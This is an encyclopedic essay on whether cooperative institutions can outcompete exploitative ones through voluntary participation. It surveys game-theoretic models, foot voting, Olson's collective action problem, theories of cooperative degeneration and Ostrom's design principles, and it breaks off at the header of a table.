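# Can a cooperative system outcompete exploitative ones through voluntary participation?

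## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Whether a cooperative system can outcompete exploitative ones through voluntary participation is a question in game theory, economics and economic history. It asks whether institutions that benefit all their members can displace those that profit at some people's expense, when nobody has to join. These institutions range from village irrigation associations to treaties among states. One answer is that they can, because people who are free to choose will go where the terms are better, and exploitative institutions will run out of people to exploit. Others reply that cooperation breaks down from within, since each member does better by taking the shared benefit without contributing. A third view is that cooperatives work well enough once they exist, but incumbents use their power over credit, law and markets to keep them small.

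### Cooperative, exploitative, voluntary

A cooperative system is an institution whose rules leave every member better off than they would be without it, and whose members share the gains and the control. The International Cooperative Alliance, the cooperative movement's world federation, defines a cooperative more narrowly in *Cooperative identity, values & principles*, as an autonomous association of people who join voluntarily and meet their common needs through an enterprise they jointly own and democratically control, normally with one vote each. By the definition used here, a treaty can be a cooperative system without being an enterprise, and a registered cooperative is not one if it leaves some of its members worse off.

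The federation's 1995 principles open membership to anyone able to use a cooperative's services and willing to accept the responsibilities. A draft revision from June 2026, the International Cooperative Alliance's *ICA Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (2026), keeps the definition but allows restrictions on membership that are "reasonable and related to the cooperative's purpose". Such restrictions matter here because a cooperative cannot absorb its rivals' members if it turns them away, however good its terms are.

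An exploitative system is an institution in which some people gain by keeping others worse off than they would be under a feasible alternative. Philosophers broadly agree that exploitation means taking unfair advantage, but disagree about what makes the advantage unfair. The victim need not end up worse off than before. In the standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, and the hiker gladly pays because the alternative is death. Exploitative institutions can therefore attract willing participants, and the freedom to refuse does not by itself remove them.

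The way two sides split the gain from an exchange is an unreliable measure of unfairness. Suppose an hour of work is worth $10 to an employer, the worker needs $2 an hour to subsist, and the wage is $3. The exchange creates $8 of gain, of which the employer keeps $7 and the worker $1, which looks like exploitation. But if the thirsty hiker in the desert values staying alive at $1 million, she collects about 99.9% of the gain and the seller 0.1%. By the same measure, she would be exploiting the seller.

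The economist John Roemer proposed testing for exploitation by comparing the present arrangement with a possible alternative. Roughly, one group exploits another if three things hold: the second group would do better by withdrawing with a specified share of the assets, the first group would then do worse, and the first group dominates the second. Feudal serfs were exploited by this test, because if they had withdrawn with their own labour and land, they would have stopped paying the lord and lost nothing of value. For wage labour under capitalism, Roemer let the workers withdraw with an equal share per head of all tradable property. A factory that exploits no one by the feudal standard may well exploit its workers by this one. Critics have objected that the dominance condition looks like an afterthought. The comparison with an alternative is still the most useful part for a question about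 competition, because a working cooperative nearby is direct evidence that an alternative is feasible.

Participation is voluntary if people may decline to join, and may leave, without being punished. People disagree about whether someone who takes a badly paid job for want of anything better does so voluntarily. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that such a choice is voluntary as long as the people who narrowed the worker's options acted within their rights. Olsaretti (2009), in *The free market, force and choice*, rejects that definition as implausible. On her account, a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, so a worker who must accept any wage or suffer severe hardship is in the same position as a man who hands over his money at gunpoint. A review of her book, Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objects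 that coercion requires a coercer, whereas on her account people can be forced without anyone forcing them. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (2022) argues that a libertarian could accept her account of voluntary action without having to accept her conclusions about the market.

The dispute is partly about the word "voluntary", but it affects how one reads the evidence. If the hungry worker's consent counts as voluntary, a full payroll shows that the employer beats the available alternatives; otherwise, it shows only that the alternatives are terrible. Under the narrower definition, freedom from punishment, participation is voluntary if nobody penalises refusal, and the quality of the alternatives can be measured separately.

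### What people get by staying out

Economists call that quantity, what a person gets by not joining, the outside option. In the CORE Econ textbook's *The firm and its employees*, a worker called Maria earns $12 an hour, or $10 after allowing for the effort the job costs her. At $10 an hour, she gets $54,600 over 156 weeks of 35 hours. If she lost the job, she would spend 44 weeks unemployed, at the equivalent of $6 an hour, and the rest of the period in other work worth $9 an hour, for a total of $44,520, which is her outside option. Her employer could worsen her terms by almost $10,080 over the period before she would be better off leaving.

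The participation constraint is the requirement that each person gets at least their outside option by joining. CORE Econ's *The importance of options outside of the game* illustrates it with a metals company in the town of Kellogg and a worker who breathes its emissions. Dirtier technology raises profit and lowers the worker's quality of life, and the two, with profit in millions of dollars, always add up to 220. The outside options are a quality of life of 50 for the worker and a profit of $60 million for the company. At very high emissions the company would earn $210 million, but the worker would leave because their quality of life would be 10. At high emissions the company earns $169 million and the worker stays, with a quality of life of 51. Bargaining and law can move the outcome anywhere between the two constraints but not beyond them.

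In CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, when the worker's outside option rises from 50 to 80, the most the company can earn while keeping its worker falls from about $170 million to about $140 million. A cooperative employer in the next town could have the same effect, even if nobody from Kellogg ever moved there. But the cooperative could then fail to attract workers, because a company that improves its terms just enough keeps its people.

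### The public goods game

The participation constraint concerns whether people join. Game theorists use the public goods game to study whether people contribute once they have joined. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) describes a typical version. An experimenter gives six players one dollar each, and each player may put the dollar into a common pool or keep it. The experimenter then triples the pool and divides it equally among all six, whether or not they put anything in.

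If all six players contribute $1, the pool triples from $6 to $18 and each player gets $3. But a player gets back only 50 cents from her own dollar, one sixth of the $3 it becomes. Whatever the others do, contributing leaves her 50 cents poorer than keeping the dollar. A free rider, someone who takes the shared benefit without contributing, always finishes a dollar ahead of the contributors in the same group.

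| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $3.00 | – | $18 |
| 5 | $2.50 | $3.50 | $16 |
| 3 | $1.50 | $2.50 | $12 |
| 1 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $8 |
| 0 | – | $1.00 | $6 |

If the experimenter multiplies contributions by r and the group has N members, contributing benefits the group when r is greater than 1 but loses the individual money when r is less than N, so the two interests conflict when r is between 1 and N. If the group has only two players and contributions are still tripled, each dollar returns $1.50 to its giver, so even a selfish player contributes. According to Hauert and colleagues, many people in experiments contribute a good deal at first, but when the group plays repeatedly, contributions fall to nothing within a few rounds.

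Real groups have a further difficulty, because nobody knows what the shared good is worth to anybody else. Villagers deciding on a drainage scheme can each pretend to care little about it in order to pay less. Mechanism design theory studies which rules could get around this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) reviews a set of payments, devised by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, that produces the efficient decision. But once people know what the good is worth to them, some would rather stay out, so the payments work only if participation is compulsory. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that when participation is voluntary and a project needs unanimous consent, the probability of funding it tends to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples this happens even though everyone knows that they could all be better off together.

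The Academy suggests that this may help explain why English villages enclosed fields and drained marshes much earlier than French ones, since French villages required unanimity and English villages did not. If so, the English advantage came from letting some villagers overrule others, and that does not support the case for voluntary participation. But the theorem covers only groups in which any member can block the project, and many cooperatives can go ahead with whoever signs up.

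Going ahead without the others is much easier when the benefit is excludable, meaning that the institution can withhold it from people who have not joined. A swimming club can lock its gate, but a flood wall also protects houses whose owners paid nothing. If the six players could divide the tripled pool among contributors only, each contributor would get $3 however many others took part. Keeping the money would bring only $1, so no one would be tempted to do it.

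Excluding non-members does not prevent adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts mainly the people who cost it most, because it does not separate high-cost applicants from low-cost ones. Suppose ten colleagues set up a dental plan. Five expect bills of $100 a year and five expect $500, and only they know which. Covering everyone costs $300 a head. Unless the five with good teeth care a great deal about insurance, they will decline to pay $300 for an expected $100 of treatment. The price then rises to $500 for those who remain, and the plan no longer shares costs between the two groups. Equal sharing of income carries a similar risk, since the people who could earn most elsewhere have the most to gain by leaving.

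### Three senses of "outcompete"

"Outcompete" can mean at least three things. A cooperative system may draw members away from its rivals. It may do better per member, which for a firm could mean higher pay or output per worker. Or cooperative organisations may form and survive at higher rates than other types, until they make up the majority of organisations.

A cooperative can do better per member than a rival without drawing people away from it or growing faster. Imagine a taxi cooperative whose ten drivers each make $30 an hour, in a town where a conventional company pays its 200 drivers $22. Drivers at the company want to join, but the ten vote to admit nobody, because newcomers would compete for the same passengers. Meanwhile, the company uses its profits to open in five more towns.

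A type of organization can also survive well but remain rare because few are founded. If the number founded each year and the share that closes each year both hold steady, the population settles at the number founded divided by the share that closes. If a country gains two taxi cooperatives a year and 5% of its cooperatives close each year, it ends up with 40. If it gains fifty taxi companies a year and 10% of its companies close each year, it ends up with 500. The companies outnumber the cooperatives by more than twelve to one, even though they are twice as likely to close in any given year. Worker cooperatives, which are firms controlled by their workers with one vote each, fit this pattern fairly closely.

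A system can attract members without offering better terms. A company that pays a large signing bonus and cuts wages a year later may recruit faster than an honest rival as long as newcomers cannot see what happened to earlier recruits.

### How behaviour spreads in the models

Evolutionary game theory studies which ways of behaving take over a population when people, instead of calculating the best choice, copy those who do better. In the version that Hauert and colleagues use, a person now and then picks someone else at random and compares payoffs. If the other person did better, she adopts that person's behaviour with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population this gives the replicator equation,

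ẋ = x(P − P̄),

where x is the share of people who behave in a certain way, P is their average payoff, P̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, and ẋ is the speed at which the share changes. Behaviour that pays more than average spreads, and behaviour that pays less shrinks.

When a large population plays the six-person game in random groups, contributors earn on average 50 cents less than free riders, so the equation for the share of contributors, x, becomes ẋ = −0.5x(1 − x). This is negative for any mixture of the two types, so contributors dwindle whether they start at 90% or at 10%. As people copy those who earn more, average earnings fall from near $3 towards $1. Hauert and colleagues then change the game by letting people stay out of it for a small safe income.

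The outcome depends a good deal on how contributors are spread across groups. Hauert and colleagues give an example with groups of ten and contributions multiplied by five. One group has eight contributors, who gain $3 each, and two free riders, who gain $4 each. The other has two contributors, who gain nothing, and eight free riders, who gain $1 each. Free riders earn a dollar more than contributors within each group, but across both groups contributors average $2.40 and free riders $1.60, because most contributors are in the group where contributing is common. A person who looks only at her own group will copy a free rider, while one who looks at the whole population is more likely to see that contributors do better. Much of the case for cooperative systems depends on people looking beyond their own group and on contributors staying together.

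A habit is also easier to copy than an institution, because one person can start free riding alone but copying a credit union takes a group. Whether people copy an exploitative institution also depends on whose success they notice. If they look at the owner's income rather than the average worker's, they may try to found a similar one.

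## The view that better terms draw people in

The optimistic answer goes back at least to John Stuart Mill's *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848 and revised over the next two decades. Mill thought workers would not accept wage labour forever. Some would become partners of a capitalist who shared the profits. But if mankind kept improving, he expected worker cooperatives to predominate in the end, with workers owning the capital together and electing their managers. Mill rejected confiscation and tried to show how workers could make this change by free choice alone.

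### Mill's prediction

Mill thought hired workers have no reason to do more than the least they can get away with, whereas people who share the proceeds have reason to do their best. The workers' associations that sprang up in Paris after the revolution of 1848 had stricter rules than ordinary workshops, yet members obeyed them more carefully because they had made the rules themselves. More output pays for better terms, and better terms attract good workers. As cooperatives multiply, only the least valuable workers will still accept a bare wage, so an owner of capital can either employ them or lend to the cooperatives. Mill expected owners to lend, at a falling rate of interest, and perhaps in the end to exchange their capital for annuities that run out after a set term. The workers would then own all the capital without having seized it.

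Here adverse selection hurts the employer, who is left with the workers nobody else wants. Equal pay exposes a cooperative to the same risk. Almost all the Paris associations began with equal wages but switched to a guaranteed minimum plus pay according to work done.

The prediction also depends on how cooperatives treat newcomers. In the Paris associations that kept to their original plan, a new worker brought only labour and became a full member at once, with a smaller share of the profits for the first few years. Members could leave at any time but took no capital with them. Most of the contracts included what cooperators now call an asset lock, which stops members from dividing or selling the accumulated capital, even if the association breaks up.

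Mill expected nothing from cooperatives that hired workers without giving them a share of the profits, as the manufacturing society at Rochdale in Lancashire had begun to do. He thought a single owner could take sensible risks and try new methods more readily than a body of members could, and that a cooperative's only advantage was that everyone who worked there cared how well it did. A capitalist who adopted profit sharing would therefore easily beat a cooperative that had dropped it.

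Mill's evidence for the prediction was thin. He counted more than a hundred successful associations in Paris, leaving out the failures, and reported that about twenty had survived the political reaction after 1848 and the difficult trading years from 1854 to 1858. Mill took this as a sign of great vitality, since the police had harassed them and the government was hostile, but it also suggests that most of the successful associations had not survived. *Justice, Independence, and Industrial Democracy* points to signs that his enthusiasm had faded by the time he drafted a book on socialism.

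### Choosing a town, choosing a community

Mill's workers choose among employers. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), by the economist Charles Tiebout, applies similar reasoning to towns. Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had argued that no market could settle how much to spend on public goods, because people hide what a good is worth to them, like the villagers with their drainage scheme. Tiebout replied that this need not hold for local spending, because people can choose where to live. A family that wants good schools can move to a town that has them and pay the taxes there. Tiebout compared this to a shopping trip, since the move reveals what the family wants much as a purchase does. Choosing between institutions by moving to the preferred one is now called foot voting.

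Tiebout's model rests on seven assumptions. People move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so that no job ties them down. One town's services do not affect its neighbours. Each town has a best size, at which its services cost least per resident, and towns below that size recruit while towns at it try to stay as they are. A town has a best size because some resource is fixed. In Tiebout's example, a town of 13,000 needs 500 yards of beach and has 600, so it cannot double its population. Others who want to live there have to accept the nearest substitute. Zoning rules and quiet agreements among estate agents keep the numbers down.

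Tiebout's residents have different tastes, so they sort themselves, with swimmers in one town and golfers in another, and neither town displaces the other. One town would displace the other only if most people agreed on which was better. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) proved a rigorous version of Tiebout's result, but only with assumptions that make the public goods essentially private. When he relaxed them, he found cases in which people never settle into a stable pattern, or settle into a wasteful one.

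According to *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs'*, the economist James Buchanan saw mobility itself as a cause of inefficiency. This could happen when households share a fixed cost. If 1,000 households split $1 million, each pays $1,000, but if 200 of them move out, the remaining 800 pay $1,250 each. The movers have no reason to take this increase into account. Leaving a bad institution can therefore make things worse for the people who stay.

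*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) describes a thought experiment about completely free movement. Anyone can create any world, with any inhabitants, by imagining it, and those inhabitants can do the same and move to the worlds they create. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world where they would rather live. No monarch can exploit their subjects in a stable world. If a monarch collects $30 a month from each subject and provides order worth $10 to each, every subject would be $20 a month better off in the same world without the monarch, so they would all move there. The same holds for any group of people whom the rest would be better off without.

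Competition for members also sets what each person gets. No community will admit someone who takes more from it than he brings. But if one community offers a person much less than he brings, another gains by offering him slightly more, and the bidding continues until he receives roughly what he adds. This protects people from exploitation but does not make them equal, since someone who adds little will get little. A community can divide everything equally only as long as every member accepts equal division, because members who reject it will leave.

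The nearest real equivalent is what Nozick calls the framework, a society in which people may found communities, join any that will have them, and leave. Nobody has to design the best community in advance, because people try many kinds and abandon the bad ones. (Earlier in the book Nozick turns a similar thought against socialists, asking why workers do not simply found firms of their own.)

Nozick acknowledges that the real world falls well short of his model. There may not be enough like-minded people to fill the community you want. Communities can harm one another, and it costs money to find out about them and to move. Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He adds in a footnote that people who would all gain by leaving together might stay because they cannot agree on how to divide the gain.

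### When migrants take up the local norm

Mill, Tiebout and Nozick all describe people moving to better communities, but they say little about whether those communities keep their character as newcomers arrive. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study culture with methods from evolutionary biology, published a model of this in 2009. In the model, societies have self-sustaining norms. If most people help maintain the canals and punish those who don't, anyone who stops helping ends up worse off, as does a lone volunteer in a society where hardly anyone helps. Both situations can last, although people are better off in the first. People copy neighbours who do well, and so adopt whichever norm is common locally, and they move towards the better-off society more often than away from it.

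Suppose two villages have 1,000 people each, and every year 2% of the worse-off village moves to the better-off one while 1% moves the other way. The better-off village grows until 1% of its people equals 2% of the other's, at about 1,333 and 667. If newcomers adopt the local norm, the better norm spreads to two thirds of the population without war or either village dying out. The other norm survives because fewer people leave the worse-off village as it shrinks, and those who still arrive adopt its ways. Boyd and Richerson likewise show that when local learning is strong enough to preserve the differences between societies, the attractive norm always predominates but never eliminates the other.

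The model avoids an old objection to theories in which good groups replace bad ones, namely that free riders spread inside a good group faster than the group can spread. *Transmission coupling mechanisms* explains that the usual criticisms do not apply to selection among several stable states. If a group already punishes free riding, free riders do worse there, so the group stays good long enough for people to join or copy it.

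In Boyd and Richerson's model, a better norm can lose if migration outpaces local learning, because the outcome then depends on the societies' initial sizes as well as their attractiveness. A cooperative society of 100 people next to one of 10,000 would double in a year if 1% of its neighbours moved in, and the newcomers would make up half of it before they had learned its norms.

Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, quantifies this with a harsher model. A group of cooperators, fixed in size, is surrounded by a much larger population of free riders. The group is better off, so free riders move in, each replacing a cooperator. Each cooperator gives up 0.2 in payoff, and the group punishes free riders. With Mesoudi's figures, the two types do equally well when half the group cooperates. At 60% cooperators, a cooperator's payoff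 is 1.36 and a free rider's is 1.30. At 40%, the payoffs are 1.14 and 1.20.

When no one in the model learned from others, migration of at most 10% per step wiped out cooperation over several thousand steps. When one person in ten copied the local majority at each step, cooperation vanished within about a hundred steps, because people copied free riders once they were the majority. When about four in ten copied the majority, cooperation survived at a high level. Strong punishment combined with copying successful people had a similar effect. The model's assumptions work against cooperation, since every migrant arrives as a free rider and the successful group cannot grow, so it is encouraging that moderate learning is enough to sustain it.

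Real migrants seem to learn at roughly this rate. Mesoudi cites a study of four generations of migrants in the United States, in which 13 of 26 attitudes had moved at least halfway towards local values by the second generation and 23 by the fourth. He cautions that the comparison is loose because nobody has measured whether migrants learn by copying the majority.

Boyd and Richerson made larger claims in a 2008 *Nature* essay, arguing that selective migration spreads institutions that promote efficiency, order and equality. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?*, found their historical examples weak. He objects that institutions depend on many habits at once, so a fairly small amount of graft and violence, as in 1920s Chicago, can subvert a legal system that relies on widespread honesty. He also notes that Japan made good use of foreign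 ideas between 1860 and 1930 without mass immigration. This helps the optimists in a way, because a better system can then spread to people who never move.

### The argument in five premises

These authors disagree about a good deal, but the case for cooperative systems that one can build from them has the same structure throughout:

1. People can see which system treats them better.
2. They can move to it.
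3. The better system can admit them.
4. It stays better as it grows.
5. Its rivals cannot stop them.

If all five hold, an exploitative system loses its members until it changes its terms or has nobody left to exploit.

This view assumes that people can tell better terms from worse ones. Somin (2018), in *Foot Voting, Decentralization, and Development*, argues that people choosing where to live have better reasons to inform themselves than voters do, because their own decision settles where they live, while a single vote rarely settles an election. They may not need to know much. In some models, people inspect the empty places around them and move to the most profitable, which takes a lot of foresight. In *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, simulated players move only in response to their last interaction, and cooperation still benefits.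 The assumption fails when the bad terms appear only after people join, as when a company pays a signing bonus and later cuts wages, or when an institution controls what its members hear about life outside.

To move to a community with better terms, most people would have to leave behind a job, a home or land. In Bali, farmers who share water organise in irrigation associations called subaks, and those that synchronise their planting get better harvests. Farmers could have moved to the better-run subaks, but *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* reports little evidence that they did, perhaps partly because of a patchwork of land rights. Moving can still be worthwhile when people lose only a moderate amount by it. In a model described by the physics organisation AIP, moving sets cooperators back but often still benefits them, because it lets them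 get away from free riders. Better terms fail to draw people in when leaving would lose them more than the terms are worth, or when the better community does not exist yet and founding it would take many people who cannot agree on the terms.

Better terms can only draw in people whom the cooperative will admit. Mill's associations took anyone who could work, but Tiebout's towns take nobody once they are full. In the experiment in *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration*, subjects voted on whether another player could join a better-off group. Only 12% agreed when the newcomer would lower the group's return, compared with 66% when the return would stay the same and 94% when it would rise. Badly exploited people often have little money or training to bring, so those who most need better terms are likely to be turned away. People can still copy a full cooperative, though, unless it depends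 on something scarce, such as a beach.

A cooperative's terms can get better or worse as it grows. Nozick mentions a community whose total income is the square of its membership, so 100 members would get 100 each and 200 members would get 200 each. People would keep leaving for the largest community. On Tiebout's beach, by contrast, every resident beyond 13,000 makes things worse. An insurance pool is closer to Nozick's case, and a fishing ground is closer to Tiebout's. Growth can also spoil a cooperative if newcomers arrive faster than they learn its norms, or if members start hiring newcomers instead of admitting them as members.

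Employers and states have often used law or force to stop people leaving, and Nozick saw that someone would have to enforce freedom of movement against communities that wanted to restrict it. Rivals of a cooperative system can also keep their people by improving their own terms, as the metals company in Kellogg could. Mill expected this, and thought private firms would eventually have to share profits with all their workers.

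## The view that cooperation is undone by its own members

People who hold this second view reject the optimists' fourth premise, that a better system stays better as it grows. They think a cooperative can fail even without an enemy. Its members may hold back their contributions and leave the work to others, or the cooperative may do so well that they would rather not share it with newcomers.

### Why large groups fail to act

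In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested members of a large group will not act to further their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers them a separate reward. He thought this was true even if everyone in the group agreed on what they wanted and how to get it. Social scientists had taken it for granted that people with a common interest would act together to further it.

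Suppose a drainage channel costs $1,000 to dig, is worth $10,000 in all to the farms along it, and drains every farm whether or not the owner paid. With four equal farms, each gains $2,500, so any one farmer would dig the channel alone rather than go without. With fifty farms, each gains $200. Nobody would dig alone, but six neighbours could split the cost and come out ahead, and each would notice if another dropped out. With 5,000 farms, each gains $2. More than 500 farmers would have to split the cost to come out ahead, and nobody would notice if one dropped out.

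Olson called a group like the four farms privileged and expected it to get its channel. A group like the fifty is intermediate and may or may not get one. The 5,000 are a latent group and will dig nothing. Finding people, bargaining with them and paying staff also cost more as numbers grow. But small groups usually provide less than the best amount, and their largest member tends to pay for the others. If one of the four farms stood to gain $7,000, its owner would probably dig the channel while the rest paid nothing.

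A sensible farmer may refuse to pay even though there will be no channel if everyone refuses. In Olson's comparison, all wheat growers would like a higher price, but a grower who cuts his own output to raise it sells less wheat at the same low price. Collecting pledges and going ahead only if enough people sign does not solve the problem. If the scheme can go ahead without one person, each person does better by refusing, and if it needs every signature, each person can demand a bribe for theirs.

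Olson's broadest evidence is that no major modern state has funded itself through voluntary contributions, even though governments can call on patriotism, ideology and a shared language, and provide law and order that everyone needs. This shows that voluntary giving falls short of what large groups need, but not that people give nothing.

A latent group will act only if its members have a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributes. Compulsory union membership is a penalty of this kind, and Olson thought most unions could not survive without some form of it. A farmers' association could instead sell its members cheap insurance and use the proceeds to lobby for them. He believed that large lobbies generally attract members through services like this, regardless of what they achieve in the legislature.

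Olson's argument applies only to benefits that non-contributors can't be excluded from, so it covers some parts of a cooperative and not others. A workshop pays only the people who work there, but those people share the gains from each other's effort. If ten members split the profits equally, one whose extra work adds $50 to the profits gets $5 of it. Even so, Putterman (2006), in *Labor-Managed Firms*, reports that studies have more often than not found that profit sharing raises effort, partly because workers become more willing to show disapproval of a colleague who slacks off.

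### Failing, or turning into an ordinary firm

Beatrice Potter, the English social investigator later known as Beatrice Webb, made the case against producers' associations in 1891. She admired the shops that customers owned and governed together, but she thought workers who tried to run their own workshops faced a dilemma. If they governed the firm, managers could not keep order among people who could dismiss them. In some Lancashire mills, an overlooker who sacked a worker with shares risked losing his own job at the next quarterly meeting. If the firm prospered, outsiders bought shares and voted to stop sharing profits with the workers, as happened at the Rochdale mill that had disappointed Mill.

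Potter examined 54 manufacturing associations. Only eight consisted entirely of members who chose their committee from among themselves, and six of those were less than about five years old. In the largest class, of 21 associations, the members governed themselves but also hired non-members. These 21 employed 1,240 people, of whom 330 were members. One of them refused to admit some workers, who then set up a rival association five minutes' walk away that also gave out work to middlemen.

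The figures do not show that the 21 had changed, since some may have hired outsiders from the start. Potter also found that only three of several hundred associations from before 1870 had survived. That is a poor record, but it is hard to say how poor without knowing how many ordinary workshops in the same trades had closed. Modern evidence is more favorable. Dow (2025) concludes in *The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me* that worker-run firms survive at least as well as similar conventional ones.

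Rosa Luxemburg, the revolutionary socialist, came to much the same conclusion as Potter but blamed the market. In *Reform or Revolution* she answered Eduard Bernstein, a German socialist who hoped that trade unions and cooperatives would gradually bring about socialism. She argued that competition forces every firm to work its people hard, to lengthen or shorten the day as orders require, and to lay people off when business is slow. Workers who own their firm must do all this to themselves. If they do, the cooperative becomes a capitalist firm, and if they put their own interests first, it eventually dissolves. Bernstein had followed Potter in blaming poor discipline. Luxemburg replied that this "discipline" was the capitalist's absolute rule, which workers could not successfully use against themselves.

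She thought a workers' cooperative could survive only if it had an assured market, which a consumers' cooperative could provide. But this would confine it to local trade in everyday goods, especially food, and exclude it from mining, textiles, oil, steel and shipbuilding. She thought cooperatives might take business from shopkeepers but would never threaten large industry.

Luxemburg's argument depends on the harshest workshop having the lowest costs, and Mill had argued the opposite. The effect of profit sharing on effort gives Mill some support. A cooperative whose members accept lower pay in a bad year also doesn't exploit them in the sense used here, because nobody else in the firm gains by keeping their pay low. It may still be a worse place to work than its founders hoped, and then people will leave.

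### Why members of a thriving cooperative hire

In *On the stability of the cooperative type of organization* (1984), the economist Avner Ben-Ner argued that cooperatives can degenerate even without bad discipline or outside pressure, because members can raise their own incomes by replacing departing members with hired workers.

Suppose ten members produce goods worth 1,000 a week and earn 100 each, while the market wage is 60. One member retires, and the other nine hire a replacement at 60 instead of admitting a new member. If output stays the same, they have 940 to share, or about 104 each. They face the same choice when the next member retires.

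| Members | Hired workers | Wages paid | Income per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 9 | 1 | 60 | 104 |
| 5 | 5 | 300 | 140 |
| 2 | 8 | 480 | 260 |
| 1 | 9 | 540 | 460 |

The firm earns 400 more than it would cost to pay all ten people the market wage, and the members divide that 400 among themselves. With m members, each gets 60 + 400/m, which rises as m falls. In the last row, a single owner employs nine people.

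Members can gain by hiring workers much less productive than themselves. If nine members produce 100 each and a tenth person costs 60 to hire, the members gain as long as he produces more than 60. A cooperative may therefore lose its character even if it is more productive than a comparable capitalist firm. Ben-Ner thought cooperatives would last best in marginal industries where working as members raises output. This fits the example, because a hired worker there would add little more than his wage.

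No member loses at any step, but the newcomer gets 60 in a firm that could pay him 100. By the definition used here, the cooperative has begun to exploit him, although he may be glad of the job. A founding rule can prevent this. Philippe Buchez, who inspired the early French associations, wanted nobody to work for one longer than a year without becoming a member. But the members who would have to keep such a rule would profit from repealing it. Putterman notes that few cooperatives in studies of how they end followed Ben-Ner's path exactly, though in some the workers sold the firm and became its employees.

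### A firm that shrinks when its price rises

In 1958 the economist Benjamin Ward published a model, prompted by Yugoslavia's worker-managed firms, in which a firm maximises income per worker instead of total profit. Such a firm behaves oddly. Suppose a cooperative pays $600 a week in rent, and its weekly output is 100 crates times the square root of the number of members, so 16 members make 400 crates and 9 make 300. At $3 a crate, income per member is highest with 16 members. The firm takes in $1,200, pays the rent, and has $37.50 left for each member.

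Now the price rises to $4. If all 16 members stay, each gets $62.50. If seven leave, the other nine sell 300 crates for $1,200 and get $66.67 each, so a one-third rise in price leads to a one-quarter fall in output. Each member helps cover the rent but also takes a share of the income. When the price rises, the rent matters less relative to income, so the members do better with fewer people to share it. By the same logic, a rent increase would give them a reason to recruit. An economy of such firms would respond to a shortage by producing less, and the best-paid cooperatives would be the least willing to admit anyone.

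The standard theoretical reply is that members should be able to sell their places. Suppose the seven could earn $37.50 a week elsewhere. Each would lose $25 a week by leaving, or $175 for all seven, while the nine who stay would gain only $37.50 between them, too little to buy the seven out. The firm would do better to grow. A seventeenth member would lower the others' pay by about 78 cents each, roughly $12.50 in all, but would earn about $24 more than elsewhere and could pay them for the place. Such sales would continue until the firm had 28 members, the number of workers a profit-maximising owner would employ at a wage of $37.50.

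Ellerman (2018), in *On some alleged ‘problems’ and alleged ‘solutions’ in the labor-managed firm literature*, rejects the premise instead. Worker cooperatives rarely expel anyone except for poor work, and in hard times they tend to cut everyone's pay or hours. An ordinary company would show the same perverse response if its controlling shareholders could force the others to sell at the old share price, which nobody would allow. The evidence also goes against Ward. Chinese collective farms produced more when the government raised prices, and Putterman describes a study in which the output of American plywood cooperatives responded to prices in the normal direction, though less than their conventional competitors' output did. That weaker response still matters for a cooperative that hopes to overtake its rivals.

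Newcomers who pay the full value of a place in the membership market end up no better off than if they had taken a job at the market wage, so the cooperative no longer has better terms to attract them with. Ellerman adds that many workers cannot afford the price, which pushes members towards hiring them instead, as the plywood cooperatives did. A buyer can even hire someone else to do the work, as owners of city taxi licences often do. Ben-Ner had also concluded that competitive markets in membership would not, in general, prevent cooperatives from becoming ordinary firms.

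Members can also leave a cooperative short of investment. If people lose their claim on the firm's capital when they leave, as in Mill's Paris associations and in Yugoslavia, older members have little reason to reinvest. A machine that costs each member $100 and adds $20 a year to pay for ten years is a good purchase, but a member who retires in three years gets back only $60. Ellerman regards this problem as real but solvable. The Mondragon cooperatives in the Basque Country keep an individual capital account for each member, which gives members a claim on profits the firm has reinvested. A newcomer's entry fee goes partly into the newcomer's own account and partly into a common reserve, whereas in a membership market the newcomer pays existing members for a place.

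### Rules that members enforce on one another

The main reply to Olson's pessimism accepts that cooperation breaks down if nobody protects it. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but shares the damage with everyone, so herders keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Taxes were one of his examples, since people grumble about them but still support them. Another was bank robbery, which society forbids instead of relying on the robber's sense of responsibility.

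Hardin asked only for a majority to agree, so his remedy also coerces those who voted against it. Whether it fits with voluntary participation depends on how easily they can leave. A farmer fined for taking too much water accepted the irrigation association's rule by joining and may leave, while a taxpayer can usually escape only by moving away.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people could write and enforce such rules without a government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she drew eight design principles from what long-lasting systems for managing shared forests, fisheries and canals had in common. Boundaries ensure that those who limit their use get the benefits of doing so. Monitoring lets people see whether others are keeping the rules, so they need not fear being the only ones who do. Graduated sanctions start small and increase for serious or repeated offences, which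 deters persistent offenders without driving out someone who breaks a rule once.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 91 studies and coded 77 individual cases. They split three of the principles into two parts each, and for each principle or part they counted only the cases with enough information. The table gives the number of successes among cases with each feature and among cases without it.

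| Design principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
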